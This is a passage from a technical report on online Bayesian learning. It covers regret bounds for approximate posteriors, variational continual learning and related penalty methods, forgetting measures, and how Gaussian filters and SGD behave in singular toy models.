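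In a regular model the full posterior is centred on an efficient estimate, so an efficient SGD estimate gives the right centre but not the width. The usual covariance formula evaluates the curvature of every observation at the final estimate, and by then a single-pass learner has discarded the data. Chen and colleagues (2020) solved this by estimating the covariance from averages over blocks of the iterates. The filter has an advantage here because it builds up its precision matrix as it processes the data.

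Knowing that a condition for SGD's guarantees is unmet can also tell us little about how well SGD will do. For a learning rate falling as t^(−0.501), the rate used in the experiments above, Chen and colleagues need t to be well above d^7.984 for valid intervals. For 10 parameters that is about 96 million, and the experiments had 10,000 observations. Although the condition was unmet to the same degree with independent and correlated inputs, averaged SGD did fairly well with independent inputs. It failed badly with correlated inputs, and some intervals almost never contained the true value.

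### The cost in prediction

A belief can be somewhat wrong and still predict well. Its predictions can be measured by regret, the total prediction loss over the stream minus the loss of the best fixed parameter θ*. For exact Bayes, the one-step losses telescope into the free energy, and regret grows only as ln n in regular models. With an approximate belief, the normalising constant at the end of one step no longer cancels with the one at the start of the next, because the approximation changes the belief between them.

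*A Generalization Bound for Online Variational Inference* (Chérief-Abdellatif, Alquier and Khan, 2019) gives a proof that avoids this cancellation. The proof covers several online variational methods, including a streaming one that reuses the latest approximation as its prior. It assumes that the loss and the variational objective are convex, but the model does not have to be correct, and the bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the data. Because the proof assumes so little about the data, its bounds are looser, mostly of order √n rather than ln n. For a million observations, √n is 1,000 and ln n is about 14.

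Theory about the errors of online variational inference remains sparse, as *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) points out. Ohn (2026), in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors*, gives a more precise account of what a given error costs. The theorem uses two distances:

- The radius εₜ is the root-mean-square distance between θ* and a random draw from the exact posterior.
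- The approximation distance αₜ is how far, in root-mean-square terms, one would have to move probability to turn the exact posterior into the approximate one (the Wasserstein distance).

The regret of the approximate learner exceeds the bound for exact Bayes by at most a constant times the sum over all steps of

εₜαₜ + αₜ²

As the exact posterior shrinks towards θ*, the same approximation error adds less expected loss, because the expected loss is flat at its minimum. Suppose the expected excess loss at a distance r from θ* is r²/2. If the exact posterior is at distance ε and the approximation lies a further α away, the extra loss is (ε + α)²/2 − ε²/2 = εα + α²/2, which decreases as ε shrinks.

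The table below gives the sums for a million observations when εₜ is 1/√t, as in a regular model. The last column shows what the loss would be if it were proportional to α alone.

| Approximation distance αₜ | Sum of εₜαₜ | Sum of αₜ² | Total | Sum of αₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√t | 14 | 14 | 29 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 at every step | 20 | 100 | 120 | 10,000 |
| 1/t^(1/4) | 123 | 2,000 | 2,120 | 42,200 |

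An approximation whose error is always about as large as the posterior radius therefore increases total excess loss only logarithmically. But the error must shrink as the posterior does. If it stays at 0.01, the squared term grows in proportion to n and eventually dominates, which agrees with the linear growth in total excess loss under a constant learning rate.

Ohn takes αₜ as given, so the theorem quantifies the effect of errors on regret without showing whether a filter keeps them small. In the main example for regular models, a sampler starts afresh after each observation and targets the posterior given all the data so far. Errors therefore can't carry over from one step to the next, but the sampler needs the old data. The regret in this example is of order ln n.

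In another of Ohn's examples, the learner makes a true single pass. Each observation concerns one of infinitely many independent parameters, and later parameters come up less often. The learner updates the first m parameters exactly and leaves the rest at their prior. In one case, with frequencies falling as j⁻² and a moderately smooth sequence, a million observations call for m of order 16, while exact updating would have to track about 1,000 parameters. Errors don't compound here because ignoring one parameter does not distort the belief about any other, whereas the parameters of a neural network interact.

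The one-pass theorem of Lee and colleagues can supply the missing αₜ where its conditions hold. Under the theorem, the estimate stays within about √(d ln t/t) of the true parameter. The exact posterior is at least as close, so the distance between the two is of the same order and the total loss is of order d(ln n)². A warm-started filter would then lose little more in prediction than exact Bayes. This argument also requires Ohn's smoothness conditions and does not cover the rare runs that the one-pass theorem excludes.

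### From these models to a neural network

The two theorems by Lee and colleagues make many assumptions that don't hold for a network trained from random weights. The network in this comparison has 610 million parameters and trains on 50 billion tokens, as in one of the experiments by Bergsma, Dey and Hestness.

| Condition in the theorems | The network |
|---|---|
| Some parameter value generated the data | No setting of the weights generated the web text |
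| The loss is nearly quadratic around one best parameter | Many weight settings give the same predictions, and some directions are flat |
| The loss is convex, at least near the true parameter | The loss has directions of negative curvature |
| The data far outnumber the parameters: batches well above d³, or a stream well above d² | d³ is about 2 × 10²⁶ and d² about 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| One-pass updates begin near the true parameter | Training begins at random weights |
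| The belief has a full covariance matrix | The optimiser stores one or two numbers per weight |

With M = 1, the warm start alone would use about 12 billion tokens, a quarter of the whole run, and the learner would have to refit the network to those tokens. Ohn's general theorem assumes a fixed target at which the expected slope is zero at every step, but it does not require the model to be correct or the loss to be convex. A filter would still have to keep αₜ small.

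Tracking may still work despite these mismatches, though it is no longer guaranteed. The conditions are sufficient, but nobody has shown that most of them are necessary. Logistic regression worked without a warm start, and 8 observations were enough for Poisson regression even though the theorem requires a "sufficiently large" constant. A network's predictions might also follow those of the full posterior more closely than its weights do, because many different settings of the weights give the same predictions.

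The last row of the table is an exception. Convergence to the full posterior is impossible there, not just unproved, if the parameters remain correlated in that posterior, as they generally do in a regular model. No diagonal Gaussian can approach such a posterior in total variation distance, however much data arrives.

A more direct test is to process the same data in different orders. The full posterior doesn't depend on the order, so if two orders lead to beliefs a distance D apart, at least one belief is at least D/2 from the full posterior. In the earlier θ² example, the two orders gave Gaussians about 0.09 apart in total variation, so at least one was off by 0.045 or more. For networks, the comparison should use predictions, and agreement between orders would not prove that either run was right.

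Bergsma, Dey and Hestness in effect ran this test by placing code-heavy text at different positions in the training run. The position affected the final loss, so the predictions in at least some of those runs must have differed from those of the full posterior. The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from accumulated approximation errors, because the learning-rate schedule also gave the text a different weight at each position.

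## Reusing an approximate posterior as the next prior: variational continual learning

In continual learning, a network receives its data as a series of tasks and loses access to each task's data before the next one begins. It might learn to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and later be tested on every digit it has seen. Networks trained by plain gradient descent fit each new task but lose much of what they learned on earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Bayes' rule suggests using the posterior from the old tasks as the prior for the new one. Many researchers have tried this with neural networks, and their experiments test what happens when that posterior is only approximate.

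### Task order as a test

Since the full posterior doesn't depend on the order of the data, a final belief that changes with task order must contain approximation errors. Low accuracy on an old task is weaker evidence of such errors, because the model may be unable to fit all the tasks together, even with exact inference. If joint training, which gives the same model all the tasks at once, succeeds and sequential training fails, the sequential approximations are the likely cause.

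Most experiments measure accuracy rather than order effects. Adel's (2025) survey *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* describes a common measure called backward transfer, which is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the end of training on each task and the end of the whole series. If a network's accuracy on the first task falls from 99 to 80 per cent, that task contributes −19 points to the average.

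In the earlier example with two parameters, the final means depend on the order of the observations. When the observation of the sum came before that of the first parameter, the diagonal filter that matches precisions ended with means of 1.45 and 0.95. In the opposite order, it ends with the exact posterior means, 1.83 and 0.15. Observing the first parameter alone creates no correlation, so the diagonal belief is still exact when the second observation arrives. The filter's variances are 0.048 and 0.091 in both orders, smaller than the exact values of 0.084 and 0.160.

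### The variational objective

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, applied this recursion to neural networks. Let qₜ₋₁ be the approximate belief after t − 1 tasks and Dₜ the data of task t. Bayes' rule would give qₜ₋₁(θ) p(Dₜ | θ)/Zₜ, where Zₜ is a constant. Variational continual learning (VCL) chooses the member q of a simple family that minimises the divergence from this target:

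KL(q ‖ qₜ₋₁ p(Dₜ | θ)/Zₜ) = E_q[ln q − ln qₜ₋₁] − E_q[ln p(Dₜ | θ)] + ln Zₜ

The first term on the right is KL(q ‖ qₜ₋₁), and the last doesn't depend on q. Minimising the whole expression is therefore the same as maximising

E_q[ln p(Dₜ | θ)] − KL(q ‖ qₜ₋₁)

The first term rewards a good fit to the new task, and the second penalises moving away from the old belief. Unlike BONG, VCL takes many steps on this objective and makes many passes through the task's data. The repeated passes don't count the evidence twice, because the prior stays at qₜ₋₁ until the task ends.

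Nguyen and colleagues used a diagonal Gaussian, for which the divergence is a sum over the weights. If a weight's old mean and standard deviation are μ₀ and σ₀ and its new ones are μ and σ, its contribution is

ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

Moving the mean by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the penalty if σ₀ is 1, but 50 if σ₀ is 0.01. Weights that earlier tasks determined precisely therefore hardly move, while the others can still change. The expected log-likelihood has no closed form for a network, so the algorithm estimates it from random draws of the weights.

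Nguyen and colleagues expected that repeated approximations might accumulate errors, so they also tested a version that stores a small sample of old data, called a coreset. The algorithm leaves the coreset out of the belief it passes on. To make predictions, it updates a copy of that belief on the coreset, then discards the copy afterward. When an example leaves the coreset, the next update to the passed-on belief includes it, so each stored example counts once. This version is not a strict filter, because it revisits old observations.

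A network can use one output layer, or head, for all tasks, or it can share its lower layers and have a separate head for each task. Each separate head's weights stay at their prior until its task arrives, and no later task can overwrite them. However, someone has to tell a network with separate heads which task each test example belongs to, so a network that learned 1 versus 2 and then 7 versus 8 never has to distinguish a 1 from a 7.

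### Quadratic penalties around the old weights

A simpler group of methods keeps one weight vector and adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

(κ/2)(θ − θₜ₋₁)ᵀ Λₜ₋₁ (θ − θₜ₋₁)

Here θₜ₋₁ is the solution after the previous task, Λₜ₋₁ is a precision matrix and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Online Laplace methods set κ to 1 and add the curvature of each task's loss to Λ when the task ends. This is the filter's precision update, except that these methods evaluate the curvature at the new weights instead of the old ones.

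Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a diagonal matrix and estimates the curvature from squared gradients. The user chooses κ. EWC also keeps a separate penalty around the solution from each earlier task, which can count evidence more than once. Suppose three tasks each provide one equally precise observation of the same unknown number. The observations are 2, 1 and 3, and there is no prior. After two tasks the estimate is 1.5. Online Laplace puts a single penalty of double strength around 1.5 and ends at 2, the correct average. Separate penalties around 2 and 1.5 give 2.17, because the estimate of 1.5 already included the first observation, which therefore gets half the total weight. Nguyen and colleagues cite Huszár's argument that the separate penalties may be unnecessary, although EWC did slightly better than diagonal Laplace in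 their experiments.

These penalties are closely related to the VCL objective. With a fixed covariance, the divergence between two Gaussians is a quadratic penalty on the distance between their means. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, also describe online Laplace as the limit of VCL as the divergence is scaled towards zero. The belief then becomes so narrow that only the curvature at its centre matters.

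### Early results on digits and letters

Nguyen and colleagues compared these methods on three benchmarks. Permuted MNIST scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits in a different fixed way for each of ten tasks, and the network has a single head. Split MNIST has five tasks, each with a different pair of digits, and split notMNIST has five tasks, each with a different pair of letters in many fonts. Both use a separate head for each task. Synaptic intelligence, another penalty method, estimates a weight's importance from how the weight and its gradient changed during training. The table gives the average test accuracy, in per cent, over all tasks after training on the last one.

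| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split MNIST | Split notMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCL | 90 | 97.0 | 92 |
| VCL with coreset | 93 | 98.4 | 96 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 86 | 98.9 | 94 |
| EWC | 84 | 63.1 | 71 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 82 | 61.2 | 63 |

The penalty methods benefited from a tuned κ, a setting VCL does not have. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) raised VCL's accuracy without a coreset to 93 per cent on permuted MNIST and 98.5 per cent on split MNIST, mainly by training for much longer. Some of the apparent forgetting in the original results was therefore incomplete optimisation. Joint training of the same network on permuted MNIST reached 97 per cent, about four points higher than sequential training.

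In the networks trained on split MNIST, only one of 200 hidden units seemed to be active for each task. The others had output weights near zero and input weights near the prior, so removing them didn't change the predictions. The paper attributes this to the diagonal variational method. Because the inactive units are available for later tasks, VCL may retain earlier tasks partly by storing them in different units. Its good retention is therefore only weak evidence that the belief would track a posterior well when tasks have to share weights.

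Network size also affects the comparison. EWC scored 84 per cent on permuted MNIST with 100 units per hidden layer and 97 per cent with 2,000. A Laplace method that keeps some correlations between weights reached about 96 per cent with 100 units, close to joint training. This fits the view that a diagonal posterior loses useful information, but the figures come from separate papers with different training procedures.

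Results are much worse without separate heads. When Kessler and colleagues required a network to choose among all ten digits after the five split MNIST tasks, VCL scored 33 per cent. A network that could classify only the last two digits would score about 20 per cent. The high scores on split MNIST therefore depend heavily on telling the network which task each image comes from, information that Bayes' rule doesn't require.

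### Passing on samples from the posterior

Kessler and colleagues asked whether VCL forgets because a diagonal Gaussian is too crude. To test this, they replaced the Gaussian with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses gradients to make long moves through parameter space. Given enough time, it samples from the exact posterior for the prior and data it is given.

The data were points in a plane, with five tasks that each required separating circles from squares. The boundary between the classes continued from left to right across the tasks. A small network with 10 hidden units and a single head learned them in sequence:

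1. Sample the posterior for the first task, starting from a Gaussian prior with variance 0.1 for each weight.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the samples, choosing the number of components by its fit to held-out samples.
3. Use the mixture as the prior for sampling on the next task, and repeat.

For each task they ran 20 chains, discarded the first 1,000 steps and kept the next 10,000. They repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds. Joint training on the five tasks reached a test accuracy of 1.0, so the network could solve them all. The sequential version still forgot earlier tasks, and did not noticeably improve on single-head VCL, which uses a diagonal Gaussian. VCL with separate heads did clearly better than both. A second set of five toy tasks gave similar results.

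The sampler seemed to work. The chains passed the usual convergence checks, the mixtures had several components, and weights drawn from a mixture were as accurate on the current task as the original samples. Kessler and colleagues therefore blame the density fit, because they think the mixture removes probability from regions of weight space that matter for the next task.

Suppose, for example, that only one draw in a million from the first posterior also solves the second task. Bayes' rule would give these weights high posterior probability, because the second likelihood would favour them strongly. But 200,000 draws would contain only 0.2 of them on average, so the fit would have almost no information about their density, and the mixture's density there would depend on how its tails happen to extend. Testing accuracy on the first task can't detect this error, because these weights are a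 negligible share of those that solve the first task.

The experiment is good evidence that an approximate posterior can describe the current task well and still be a bad prior for the next one. It doesn't show that exact sequential inference fails, since only the first round of sampling used the correct prior. Another density estimator might do better, but normalising flows, which are more flexible, proved unstable as priors. The difficulty arose in a network with fewer than 200 weights, so there is little reason to expect an easy solution in large networks.

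### Exact inference in the wrong model

Kessler and colleagues also constructed a case in which every update is exact but the result is still bad. The model assumes that all observations have the same mean, but the first task's data have mean −1 and the second task's have mean 1. With a Gaussian prior, the updates are the same as in this report's opening example. After 110 observations from each task, the posterior mean is close to 0, which fits neither task. After 20 observations from the first task and 200 from the second, it is close to 0.82.

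The filter tracks the full posterior perfectly here. Performance on the first task falls because no single mean can fit both tasks, so a mixture model would be a better choice. Joint training had ruled out this explanation in the sampling experiment.

Kessler and colleagues conclude that researchers should model how the tasks arise instead of passing a posterior over weights from one task to the next. Their alternative represents each class by its mean in the network's feature space and updates the posterior over that mean exactly. It also stores 200 examples per task. On the ten-digit version of split MNIST, it scored 93.7 per cent, against 53.0 for VCL with a coreset. The network still learns its features by gradient descent on new and stored examples, so the method avoids the problem of tracking a posterior over all the weights.

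### Forgetting as inconsistent prediction

Tracking errors and the limits of the model both affect accuracy on old tasks, so accuracy alone can't separate them. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, propose a measure of forgetting that needs no task boundaries. The learner generates outcomes from its own predictions and trains on them. These outcomes contain no new information, so the predictions should stay the same on average over many simulations. If they change, the learner has lost information, and the paper defines its propensity to forget as the size of that change.

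For example, a learner with a Beta(2, 1) belief about a coin assigns probability 2/3 to heads. After one more head this probability becomes 3/4, and after a tail it becomes 1/2. The average of these two values, weighted by the learner's current predictions, is (2/3)(3/4) + (1/3)(1/2) = 2/3, so the prediction is consistent.

If we replace the belief with a single estimate that moves a quarter of the way towards each outcome, the estimate also moves from 2/3 to 3/4 or 1/2. It therefore passes the same test, even though it discards old data at a constant rate. The belief and the estimate differ in their predictions about two future tosses.

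| Learner | Probability of two heads, before | Average after one simulated toss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Constant step of 1/4 | 0.444 | 0.458 |

The formal definition covers whole sequences of future outcomes, so it would detect this kind of forgetting. A measurement that used only a classifier's output probabilities for single examples could miss it.

Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating never forgets in this sense, even if the model is wrong. This doesn't contradict the example with two means, because forgetting there meant worse performance on an old task. A high value of the measure shows that a learner isn't following Bayes' rule, but a value of zero doesn't show that it is, because a learner that ignores all data also scores zero.

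The researchers fitted a small linear regression to the same four observations in different orders. The exact posterior was the same each time, but a diagonal variational belief and a single estimate trained by gradient descent depended on the order. Neural networks had a nonzero propensity to forget throughout training on regression, classification and generation, even when the data distribution never changed. In a network that learned new classes partway through training, this propensity jumped when the classes changed. Some forgetting also seemed useful. When the researchers varied momentum and network size, networks trained fastest with an intermediate amount of forgetting, which fits the earlier argument for fading memory in an approximate filter.

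### Limiting the error that passes on

VCL's update leaves out a term that *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* derives exactly. The current belief q is equivalent to replacing each past loss ℓᵢ with a simpler function ℓ̂ᵢ, which for a Gaussian belief is at most quadratic. To reach the belief that variational inference would choose with all the data available, the next update must add

Σᵢ E_q[ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓ̂ᵢ(θ)]

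to the loss it minimises, summed over the past observations and the original prior. For a linear model with squared error and a full covariance matrix, every term vanishes. In a neural network the terms generally don't vanish, and calculating them requires the old data. Replaying a few stored examples gives a rough estimate, which helps to explain why coresets improve the results.

Melo, Abate and Gal (2024), in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, spread the risk over several earlier beliefs. With two of them, the objective becomes

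E_q[ln p(Dₜ | θ) + ½ ln p(Dₜ₋₁ | θ)] − ½ KL(q ‖ qₜ₋₁) − ½ KL(q ‖ qₜ₋₂)

If qₜ₋₁ were the exact update of qₜ₋₂, this objective would have the same solution as the VCL objective. The penalty for moving away from qₜ₋₁ has only half weight, which reduces the effect of a poor approximation on the new update. The half-weighted likelihood accounts for the data that was not used to compute qₜ₋₂. A second version gives older approximate posteriors geometrically smaller weights. The method's name comes from temporal-difference methods in reinforcement learning, which combine estimates in a similar way.

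Melo and colleagues tested both versions on two collections of photographs and on a harder form of permuted MNIST that limits how much old data a method can store. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, after ten tasks.

| Method | Permuted MNIST, hard | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored examples without a prior | 51 | 54 | 51 |
| VCL | 78 | 66 | 51 |
| VCL with coreset | 81 | 65 | 54 |
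| Several beliefs, equal weights | 88 | 69 | 56 |
| Several beliefs, geometric weights | 89 | 71 | 56 |

The gain on permuted MNIST came largely from the oldest tasks. At the end of training, accuracy on the first task was between 80 and 85 per cent with the new objectives, compared with 50 to 60 per cent for the two VCL versions. This supports the claim that errors compound. But the new objectives also replay old data differently from a coreset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging beliefs. Including more past beliefs helped only up to a point. Because the method must revisit old data, it can't serve as a single-pass filter.

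Another recent approach, from *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026), passes on less information between updates. When new data arrive, it keeps its samples of the earlier layers' weights fixed and applies Bayes' rule only to the last layer. This worked well in practice but got worse as networks became deeper and the last layer made up a smaller share of the weights.

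### From separate tasks to one shuffled stream

Ordinary pretraining mixes its data, so each batch resembles the previous ones. Abrupt task changes are a harsher test, and a formula in *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) helps show why. If the mean of a Gaussian prior is slightly wrong, the resulting error in the posterior mean for one parameter is approximately the error in the prior mean times the ratio of posterior variance to prior variance.

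Inherited errors shrink when each observation narrows the belief. In the example of estimating a mean, an error after 10 observations is about 90 times smaller after 1,000. But surprising data can widen the belief and make the errors grow. Suppose the prior is N(0, 1) and an almost noise-free observation shows that θ² is 4. The posterior splits between values near −2 and 2, so its variance is about 4, and a small error in the prior mean becomes an error about four times as large in the posterior mean. A new task is more likely to cause such a surprise than the next example in a shuffled stream.

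However, shuffling doesn't remove the problem. In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) split a dataset into chunks with the same distribution and trained on one chunk at a time, without returning to earlier ones. They compared this with training on all the data at once and with the usual series of different tasks. Both sequential settings had ten parts and used a method that replays stored examples. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

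| Dataset | All data at once | Ten similar chunks | Ten different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.7 | 63.4 | 53.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 60.6 | 50.5 | 39.0 |

About half of the loss in accuracy occurred without any change of task. With 50 chunks of CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to about 45 per cent. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on each chunk while training on it, but soon did no better on that chunk than on unseen images. Continual-learning methods, including EWC, generally did no better than plain SGD in this setting. They seem to help with changes of task but not with the more basic problem of retaining evidence from a stream.

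When Lee and Storkey averaged the network's weights from the end of every chunk, accuracy at the smallest chunk size rose by 8 points on CIFAR-100 and 12 on Tiny ImageNet. Starting from a pretrained network also reduced the loss in accuracy, to about 10 points on CIFAR-100 with chunks of 100 images. This is consistent with the one-pass theorems, which require starting near the solution.

These figures probably overstate forgetting in single-pass training. Lee and Storkey trained for 50 or 100 epochs on each chunk, which lets a network fit the chunk's peculiarities, while single-pass training makes one update per batch. They describe single-pass training as the extreme case of their setting, with one batch per chunk, but that case also has fewer updates on each example. Their main results don't separate the effect of smaller chunks from the effect of fewer updates.

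A diagonal belief can go wrong in a shuffled stream even without repeated updates. The next table shows where the precision-matching filter ends in the two-parameter example, now with 100 observations of the sum and 100 of the first parameter, all equal to 2.

| Order of the observations | First parameter | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| All observations of the sum first | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| All observations of the first parameter first | 2.00 | 2.00 |
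| Alternating, starting with the sum | 1.83 | 2.07 |
| Exact posterior, any order | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Alternating the observations removes about two thirds of the worst error in the first parameter. But the filter's standard deviation for that parameter is only 0.022, so the estimate is still about eight standard deviations from the exact answer. The error falls roughly as n^(−0.3), where n is the number of observations, while the filter's standard deviation falls as n^(−0.5). The filter therefore becomes more overconfident as the stream gets longer, even though its estimate keeps improving.

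## What a Gaussian filter does in a degenerate model

A diagonal belief can become overconfident even in a linear model with a single best answer. Neural networks add another difficulty because they are singular, so the Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives no reason to expect a Gaussian posterior. A filter may then build up a precision matrix that barely reflects the posterior's shape.

Two small models, A and B, show what can happen. The calculations do not come from a published source, but readers can check them using the formulas below.

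### Model A: a squared parameter

In Model A, y = w² + noise of variance 1, and the true value of w is 0. The expected excess loss at w is w⁴/2, which is flatter near zero than a quadratic. If every observation equals its expected value of 0, the likelihood after n observations is proportional to exp(−nw⁴/2), so the posterior has a width of order n^(−1/4) instead of the usual n^(−1/2). The learning coefficient λ is 1/4, and a Bayesian's excess loss is about 1/(4n), half that of a regular one-parameter model.

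The extended Kalman filter uses the slope of the model at its current mean, which is 2w. Each observation therefore adds 4w² to the precision S. With the noise left out, the filter follows

dw/dt = −2w³/S

dS/dt = 4w²

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dw/dS = −w/(2S), so w²S is constant. With z² denoting this constant, S² = S₀² + 8z²t, where S₀ is the initial precision. For large t, S grows as t^(1/2) and w falls as t^(−1/4), which is the posterior's scaling. The filter matches this scaling because it adds up curvature from estimates that move towards zero, whereas a Laplace approximation at w = 0 would use only the curvature at that point, which is zero.

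Noise-free SGD with a constant learning rate η follows dw/dt = −2ηw³ instead, so w falls as t^(−1/2) and the excess loss as t^(−2). The table assumes all observations are 0 and compares the exact posterior under a flat prior, the filter started from N(1, 1), and SGD started from w = 1 with η = 0.01.

| Observations | Exact posterior, standard deviation | Filter, mean and standard deviation | SGD, value of w |
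|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.219 | 0.188 | 0.447 |
| 10,000 | 0.069 | 0.059 | 0.050 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.005 |

The filter's excess loss falls at the same rate as the posterior's, but with a different constant. It is about z²/(16t), where z is the initial distance from zero in prior standard deviations. The cumulative excess loss would grow linearly in ln t, as the large-data theory predicts, but the slope would depend on the prior instead of λ.

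### How noise stops the filter

In Model A, noise has an effect of the same order as the drift, so the noise-free equations give only a scaling argument. Noise also breaks the scaling in the long run.

The quantity z = w√S is the distance between the filter's mean and the true value, measured in the filter's standard deviations. It stays constant without noise, but with noise each observation changes it by a random amount with variance 4w²/S, which is also the proportional increase in S. For small steps the average change is zero, so z behaves like a random walk with ln S as time. A one-dimensional random walk eventually reaches zero. As z approaches zero, w becomes tiny, observations add almost nothing to the precision, and S stops growing.

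The precision often stalls. If z starts at 1, only about 36 per cent of runs ever reach a 100-fold increase in precision, and 26 per cent reach a 10,000-fold increase. Starting at z = 3 raises these figures to 84 and 68 per cent, but the true value then begins three standard deviations from the mean. After the precision stalls, the mean keeps moving towards the correct value but the stated variance stays the same, whereas the exact posterior continues to narrow.

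Stalling does more damage if the true value is small but not zero. If w² is 0.01, the average of 100,000 observations would lie about three standard errors above zero. But if the filter's precision has stalled at 50 with w already close to zero, each observation multiplies w by about 1 + 2y/50. The average logarithm of that factor is 2 × 0.01/50 − 2/50² = −0.0004, so w typically halves every 1,700 observations, and the filter will probably never detect the signal.

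SGD collapses in the same way, because η takes the place of 1/S. Near zero, ln w changes by about 2ημ − 2η² per step, where μ is the true value of w², so a constant rate above μ drives w to zero. SGD can recover if the rate later falls below μ and w has not become too small. The filter can't lower its rate by itself, because its precision grows only when w is away from zero. When μ is zero and η is 0.01, noise shrinks the w in the table's last column by a further factor of about e² after 10,000 steps and e²⁰⁰ after a million.

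*Stochastic Collapse* (2023) describes this as a general property of SGD. The paper studies sets of parameters that SGD never leaves once it enters them, such as w = 0 in Model A. In neural networks, many of these sets correspond to simpler subnetworks with fewer active units or lower rank, and gradient noise can attract training to them. This attraction resembles the posterior's bias toward simple solutions, but unlike the posterior, it depends on the learning rate.

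This is also a problem for the tempered-posterior view of Hennick and De Baerdemacker, which relies on diffusion within a region, because neither SGD nor the filter diffuses at w = 0. In Model A with a true value of zero, SGD's limiting distribution is a single point, and no posterior at a finite temperature has that shape.

A natural gradient that recomputes the Fisher information at the current weight has the opposite problem. The Fisher information is 4w², so the step is η(y − w²)/(2w). At w = 0.01 with η = 0.01, an ordinary observation of y = 1 moves w by 0.5, whereas the filter with S = 100 would move it by 0.0002. The online natural gradient avoids such a large step because its average still contains the larger curvature from earlier estimates. This outdated curvature is an error in the posterior approximation, but here it keeps the algorithm stable. Amari returned to the subject with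 Park and Ozeki in *Singularities affect dynamics of learning in neuromanifolds* (2006).

### Model B: two ridges that cross

Model B is y = abx + noise, where the noise has variance 1, the input x has mean square 1, and the true product ab is 0. Every point with a = 0 or b = 0 predicts equally well, so the best parameters form two lines that cross at the origin. The expected excess loss is a²b²/2, so λ is 1/2, as in the earlier a²b² example, and the multiplicity is 2.

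The posterior concentrates around the two lines, which become its ridges. At a given a, the likelihood allows b to vary by about 1/(√n |a|). The ridge along the a-axis therefore widens towards the crossing, and the probability near each value of a is proportional to the prior times 1/|a|. The integral of 1/|a| grows logarithmically as its lower limit approaches zero, which produces an extra factor of ln n in the probability of the data and the term −ln ln n in the free energy. The crossing gains probability as n grows, but very slowly.

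In this example, x² = 1 and the extended Kalman filter starts from a Gaussian prior with mean (1, 0) and identity covariance. The slope of the prediction is (bx, ax), which equals (0, x) at the prior mean. If all n outcomes are 0, the mean does not change, and the precision of b rises to n + 1 while the precision of a stays at 1. The filter therefore describes one ridge as a long Gaussian of constant width. The table compares this Gaussian with the exact posterior for the same prior and data.

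| Observations | Probability that a is within 0.1 of zero: exact | Same: filter | Probability that a is closer to zero than b: exact | Same: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 5% | 42% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 64% | 5% | 46% | 0.04% |

The last two columns show the probability on the other ridge. The exact posterior puts nearly half its probability there, while the filter puts almost none. The filter also does not capture the growing concentration at the crossing.

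Missing half the posterior has little effect on the filter's prediction loss. The filter's total one-step loss exceeds that of the true distribution by ½ ln(n + 1), which is 4.6 after 10,000 observations. For exact Bayesian prediction, the excess is 3.5. Both excesses grow as ½ ln n to leading order, so a test based on λ alone would not detect the filter's error.

Noisy outcomes make the filter wrong about the first ridge too. The estimate of b strays from zero by about 1/√t after t observations, and each observation adds b²x² to the precision of a. Over n observations, these additions sum to roughly ln n, or about 8 after 10,000 observations if a stays near 1. This added precision is spurious, because all values of a fit equally well when b is zero.

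If the filter starts at (0, 0), both slopes are zero, so no data can move its mean or increase its precision. Even if the true product were 5, a million observations would leave the belief at the prior. SGD also stays at this point, since every gradient there is zero. A method that averages curvature over its belief, as BONG does, can leave this point because the belief includes points where a and b are not both zero. If every outcome were zero, such a filter would give each parameter a variance of about 1/√(2n) after n observations.

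### Free energies of variational approximations

The best diagonal Gaussian for Model B has a similar form. Suppose each parameter has an N(0, 1) prior and the outcomes are again all 0. The diagonal Gaussian q that minimises KL(q‖exact posterior) is centred at the crossing, and both its variances are close to 1/√n. Its variational free energy, the quantity that variational inference minimises, exceeds the exact free energy by this divergence, which grows as ln ln n. The divergence is 0.49 after 100 observations, 0.96 after 10,000 and 1.31 after a million.

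Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer prove in *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) that this is typical once the loss is written as a product of powers of the parameters. A mean-field approximation, which treats parameters as independent, then recovers the leading term, λ ln n, exactly. In the two-parameter cases they solve, it misses the ln ln n term. They found the right form for the approximation by following an algorithm that improves one factor of the belief at a time. Both factors narrow at the same rate if the two powers are equal, as in Model B, but otherwise only one narrows as n grows.

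Real models don't come in this convenient form. Bhattacharya and colleagues also tried a tiny network that predicts θ₁ tanh(θ₂x), where the true parameters are both zero. The algorithm gave the correct slope of 1/2 against ln n after a change of coordinates, but not in the original coordinates. However, the change of coordinates acts on each parameter separately, so any belief that treats the parameters as independent still does so afterward. The best mean-field free energy must therefore be the same in both versions. The failure seems to come from the updates used in the original coordinates, and a diagonal belief could have done better.

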